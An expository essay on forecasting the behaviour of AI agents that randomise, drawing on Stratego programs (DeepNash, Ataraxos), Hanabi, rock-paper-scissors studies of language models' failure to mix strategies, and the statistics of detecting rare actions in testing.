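A self-driving car has nobody to outwit, so it gains nothing by choosing its turns at random. If one route is clearly best, anyone who knows the destination can predict the route. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues use the car to argue that people should forecast whether an AI system will succeed, rather than its every action. But knowing the destination isn't enough to predict when the car will fail. In their illustration, six driving systems have the same average success rate of 62.5%. Bends in the road predict one system's failures, fog predicts another's, and the failures of two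 others follow no simple pattern. A forecaster needs a record of past trips to tell these systems apart.

An agent can also stop randomising when its opponent can't adapt. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes rock-paper-scissors games in which a win earns 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Some of the opponents are bots that follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the other player's last move. Random play averages 2/3 of a point per round against them. A player who has worked out the rule can average at least

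0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 points.

An observer who also knows the rule can then predict this player's next move from the last round. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that even strong language models stop randomising against weaker opponents and instead exploit those opponents' patterns.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) state in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that players don't need to randomize in two-player zero-sum games where they take turns and nothing is hidden, such as chess. In such games, a forecaster can again look for a best move, or a few equally good ones. The main remaining difficulty is Vingean uncertainty, since a stronger player may find a move the forecaster missed. Players who choose at the same moment may still need to randomize, because neither sees the other's choice.

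In a cooperative game, players benefit from being predictable to their teammates. In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so that only their teammates can see them, and help each other with a limited supply of hints. A teammate can learn more from a hint by knowing when the player would give it. Because the team shares one score, it never needs to randomise. A random plan's expected score is an average of the expected scores of the fixed plans it might select, so the best of those plans does at least as well. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that their program Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25 in the two-player version, with a perfect score in 77.5% of games.

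A forecaster who knows a team's conventions could predict many of its hints exactly. The team's goal doesn't determine those conventions, though. A team could agree that pointing out a red card means "play this" or "keep this", and either might work equally well. The forecaster therefore has to watch some games first, but learns far more from a few examples of a fixed convention than from a few examples of a random choice.

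### Stratego

Stratego meets all four conditions. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them, and then they take turns moving. When two pieces fight, both players see what they are, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. Each side has more than 10^33 possible set-ups, compared with 1,326 starting hands in hold'em.

DeepNash, the program that Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind, learned Stratego by playing against itself. Its training method discourages predictable play by slightly lowering the reward for actions the program takes more often than a reference strategy does, and slightly raising it for actions the program takes less often. Once the program's strategy settles, it becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In a matching-pennies example, both players start from a reference that shows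 heads 99.9% of the time. After one round of this process, one player shows heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Repeating the process provably leads to equilibrium in small games, while the evidence that it works for Stratego is how well the program plays.

DeepNash can produce billions of different set-ups. It almost always puts the Flag on the back row, often surrounded by Bombs, which most pieces can't capture. Occasionally it leaves the Flag without Bombs. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked on the project, thinks this is right because it makes the endgame harder for the opponent.

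Perolat and colleagues also describe three bluffs. In one game, DeepNash chased a strong piece with a weak Scout as if the Scout were its strongest piece, and the opponent lost a Spy trying to capture the Scout. In another, it moved its strongest piece as if it were a weak one, and the opponent lost a Colonel, the third-highest rank, attacking it. In the third, DeepNash moved a Scout toward the opponent's strongest piece as if the Scout were a Spy, which helped DeepNash win a different piece a few moves later. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often DeepNash bluffs.

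Predicting an agent's move from its goal alone can fail. In one published Stratego position, DeepNash could have captured a middling piece with its second-strongest piece. Its strategy gave some probability to three other moves and none to the capture, probably because capturing would have revealed the strong piece. An observer who assumed that a player trying to win would take the free piece would have been wrong every time.

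DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on an online platform in 2022. Sokota and colleagues point out that the strongest players had mostly left that platform, and that the opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses.

Ataraxos faced a harder test in 2025, when it played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer could adapt to Ataraxos and knew that it would not adapt to him. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It picked a new set-up at random for each game and flipped it left to right at random. Its Flag sits behind Bombs about two-thirds of the time. An observer who knew this figure exactly would still face about 0.918 bits of uncertainty over whether Bombs protect the Flag in the next game, the same as for a one-in-three bluff with a jack in Kuhn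 poker. Even if Niemeijer had seen every set-up in full, he could have estimated the figure from 20 games only to within about 21 percentage points.

Players who faced Ataraxos said that it used some bluffs less often than people do, but also tried bluffs that people consider too risky. They also noticed that it placed its Flag more often in the back corners, which people find hard to defend. These are impressions rather than counts, but they resemble poker professionals' surprise at Pluribus's donk bets. In both games, expert custom was a poor guide to how often the AI made particular choices.

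Sokota and colleagues also tested Ataraxos with less pressure against predictable play. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out its options and shifts probability towards those that do better. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from its trained strategy. Removing this penalty cut its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it reached without search. The researchers explain that the search then fitted quirks of the program's own play that other opponents don't share. They also found that relaxing a similar penalty too quickly during training made the program's choices much less varied and often made it easy to exploit.

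### Whether language models can randomise

A language model produces text by drawing each word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution. The training that turns a model into an assistant tends to make its choices less random, so it may be less suited to mixed strategies than this sampling suggests.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program with access to the model's probabilities for its next move. The program played whatever beat the most likely move. A perfectly random player would win and lose equally often on average. The large base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, won 34.4% of rounds and lost 49.4%. Meta's instruction-trained version of the same model won 17.0% and lost 67.1%. The instruction-trained version also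 became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that a model asked to answer as a survey respondent gives nearly the same answer every time, even though it can accurately describe how the answers should vary. A forecaster who asked such a model for its mixed strategy might therefore get an accurate description of good play that fails to predict how the model itself would play.

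*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six newer models with a version of matching pennies. The row player picks Top or Bottom, and the column player picks Left or Right. The payoffs below, with the row player's listed first, are for a base prize of $100 and the largest bonus.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

At equilibrium, the row player chooses Top only half the time despite its $800 prize, because any other rate would give the column player a clear best reply. A bigger prize changes only how often the column player chooses Left, which falls to one time in eight. The models were given the payoffs but not told to randomise, and no money changed hands.

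All six models chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time when they reasoned before answering. People chose it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment. An opponent who knew this could always choose Right and earn at least $195 on average, compared with $150 at equilibrium. The row player's average would drop from $187.50 to at most $105.

The models' reasoning partly explains this. Foster read a sample of replies, including 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 (the last as column player). In all 48, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for one action. In one, the model recognised that it should be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. For a single choice against an opponent at equilibrium, this reasoning doesn't lower the model's average payoff, since Top and Bottom earn the same on average. But if the model reasons the same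 way every time, an opponent who finds out can exploit it.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned random numbers. The table shows how often each model used it when the bonus was large enough to make one action tempting, and the average distance of its choices from equilibrium across all versions of the game. Even perfect play would show an error of 1 to 2 points by chance.

| Model | Decisions using the tool | Average error, in points | Could an opponent profit? |
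|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | nearly all | 2.2 | not detectably |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 4.8 | not detectably |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5.4 | yes |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 8.5 | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (largest bonus only) | 12.0 | yes |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 19.1 | yes |

To measure the profit, Foster used half of each model's recorded choices to find the opponent's best reply, then tested that reply on the other half. Against the four exploitable models, the reply earned about 4% to 14% more than equilibrium play would. The experiment shows that a weakness existed but not how quickly someone would find it, because no live opponent had to discover the pattern.

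In a separate task, Foster told the models which probabilities to use. Without the tool, they still nearly always chose the likelier action. With it, all six came within 3 points of the stated probabilities on average. In the game, most of them still had difficulty only with deciding to randomise at all. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompting method that can also help. It kept a model's average score near zero in rock-paper-scissors against ten strong bots built to exploit patterns.

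When a model has no such help, a forecaster can often predict its exact move by asking it the same question a few times. This gives a much better forecast than assuming that the model plays well. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time, but the models chose it almost every time. The forecast may not hold if the question is worded differently. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that a different description of nearly the same game made models much less likely to consider the game-theory solution.

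### Testing an agent that may randomise

A tester can often put an agent in the same situation repeatedly and choose what it knows. Someone watching ordinary poker has to wait for a starting pair to come up, but a tester who deals the cards can produce it in every trial. Each trial needs a fresh random draw, because if the tester resets the agent to the same random seed every time, hundreds of trials give no more information than one.

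A single trial is very little evidence of how often an agent makes a choice. An agent that bets the first time might always bet, or it might bet one time in ten. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), each pair of models played 50 rounds. Even that many rounds leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for a choice that an agent makes half the time.

Rare actions need many more trials. If an agent takes an action with probability *p*, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, so

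*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| How often the agent takes the action | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 8 |
| 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A tester who runs 3,000 trials without seeing an agent take a particular action can be 95% confident that the action's rate is below 1 in 1,000. The rate could still be 1 in 10,000, since an agent with that rate would have a 74% chance of never taking the action in 3,000 trials. Over a million uses, that agent would take the action about 100 times.

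Some designs make rare actions easier to find. DeepNash's designers removed any choice with a probability below 3% and rounded the rest to multiples of 1/32, because a patient opponent could otherwise wait for a rare blunder. With this rounding, 95 repeats of a decision give at least a 95% chance of seeing any given choice the program can make there. But each move takes two decisions, picking a piece and picking its destination, so a complete move could still be as rare as 1 in 1,024.

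Averages can also make an agent look more random than it is. When both actions in Foster's game were equally attractive, the models' overall choices were close to 50-50, but each model picked whichever action came first in the prompt at least 96% of the time. Foster had put each action first equally often, so the bias cancelled out. When the models had to choose with equal probability and could see their earlier choices, five of the six chose each action about half the time overall by switching actions 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences. Forecasting a 50% chance of each action would be right on average, but an opponent could do far better by expecting a switch.

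A forecast that is accurate on average is also of limited use when one act can do serious harm. Suppose the true rate of such an act is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster estimates 1 in 10,000. The error adds only about 0.002 bits to the average log loss, so the forecaster can score very well overall while badly underestimating the risk of the harmful act. Even a tester who knows the correct rate can't tell from it whether the agent will commit the act the next time it is used.

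### Forecasts that survive

Some actions are never worth taking, and a forecaster can identify them without knowing how often the agent plays each action. Brown and Sandholm note that CFR learns to avoid dominated actions, which are always worse than some alternative, as well as actions that become dominated once every player avoids those.

In Kuhn poker, for example, a forecaster can rule out an opening bet with a queen without working out the equilibrium. Given that the second player never calls with a jack or folds a king, the bet wins 1 chip from a jack and loses 2 to a king, an average of −1/2. Checking, then calling a bet two-thirds of the time, averages at least −1/3 whatever the second player does next. Ruling out dominated actions is less useful in hold'em, where few actions are dominated, and in Foster's game, where none are.

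Long-run averages also remain predictable if the agent and its situation stay the same. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an action on each use, independent of other uses, there is a 95% chance that it will take the action between about 940 and 1,060 times in a million uses. This helps people plan for the total harm from many small errors, even though they can't predict when each will happen.

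A game's rules limit what any player can do, whatever its goal or skill. In Stratego, Flags and Bombs can't move, and only Scouts can move more than one square at a time. Flags and Bombs make up seven of a player's 40 pieces, so an observer can rule out those seven once an unknown piece has moved. If the observer treats every remaining possibility as equally likely, the chance that the piece is one of the eight Scouts rises from 8/40 to 8/33. DeepNash receives this kind of deduction, which assumes nothing about how the opponent plays, as part of its input. Outside a game, testers usually have to list the possible actions themselves, and they can rule out an action only if the list is right to omit it.
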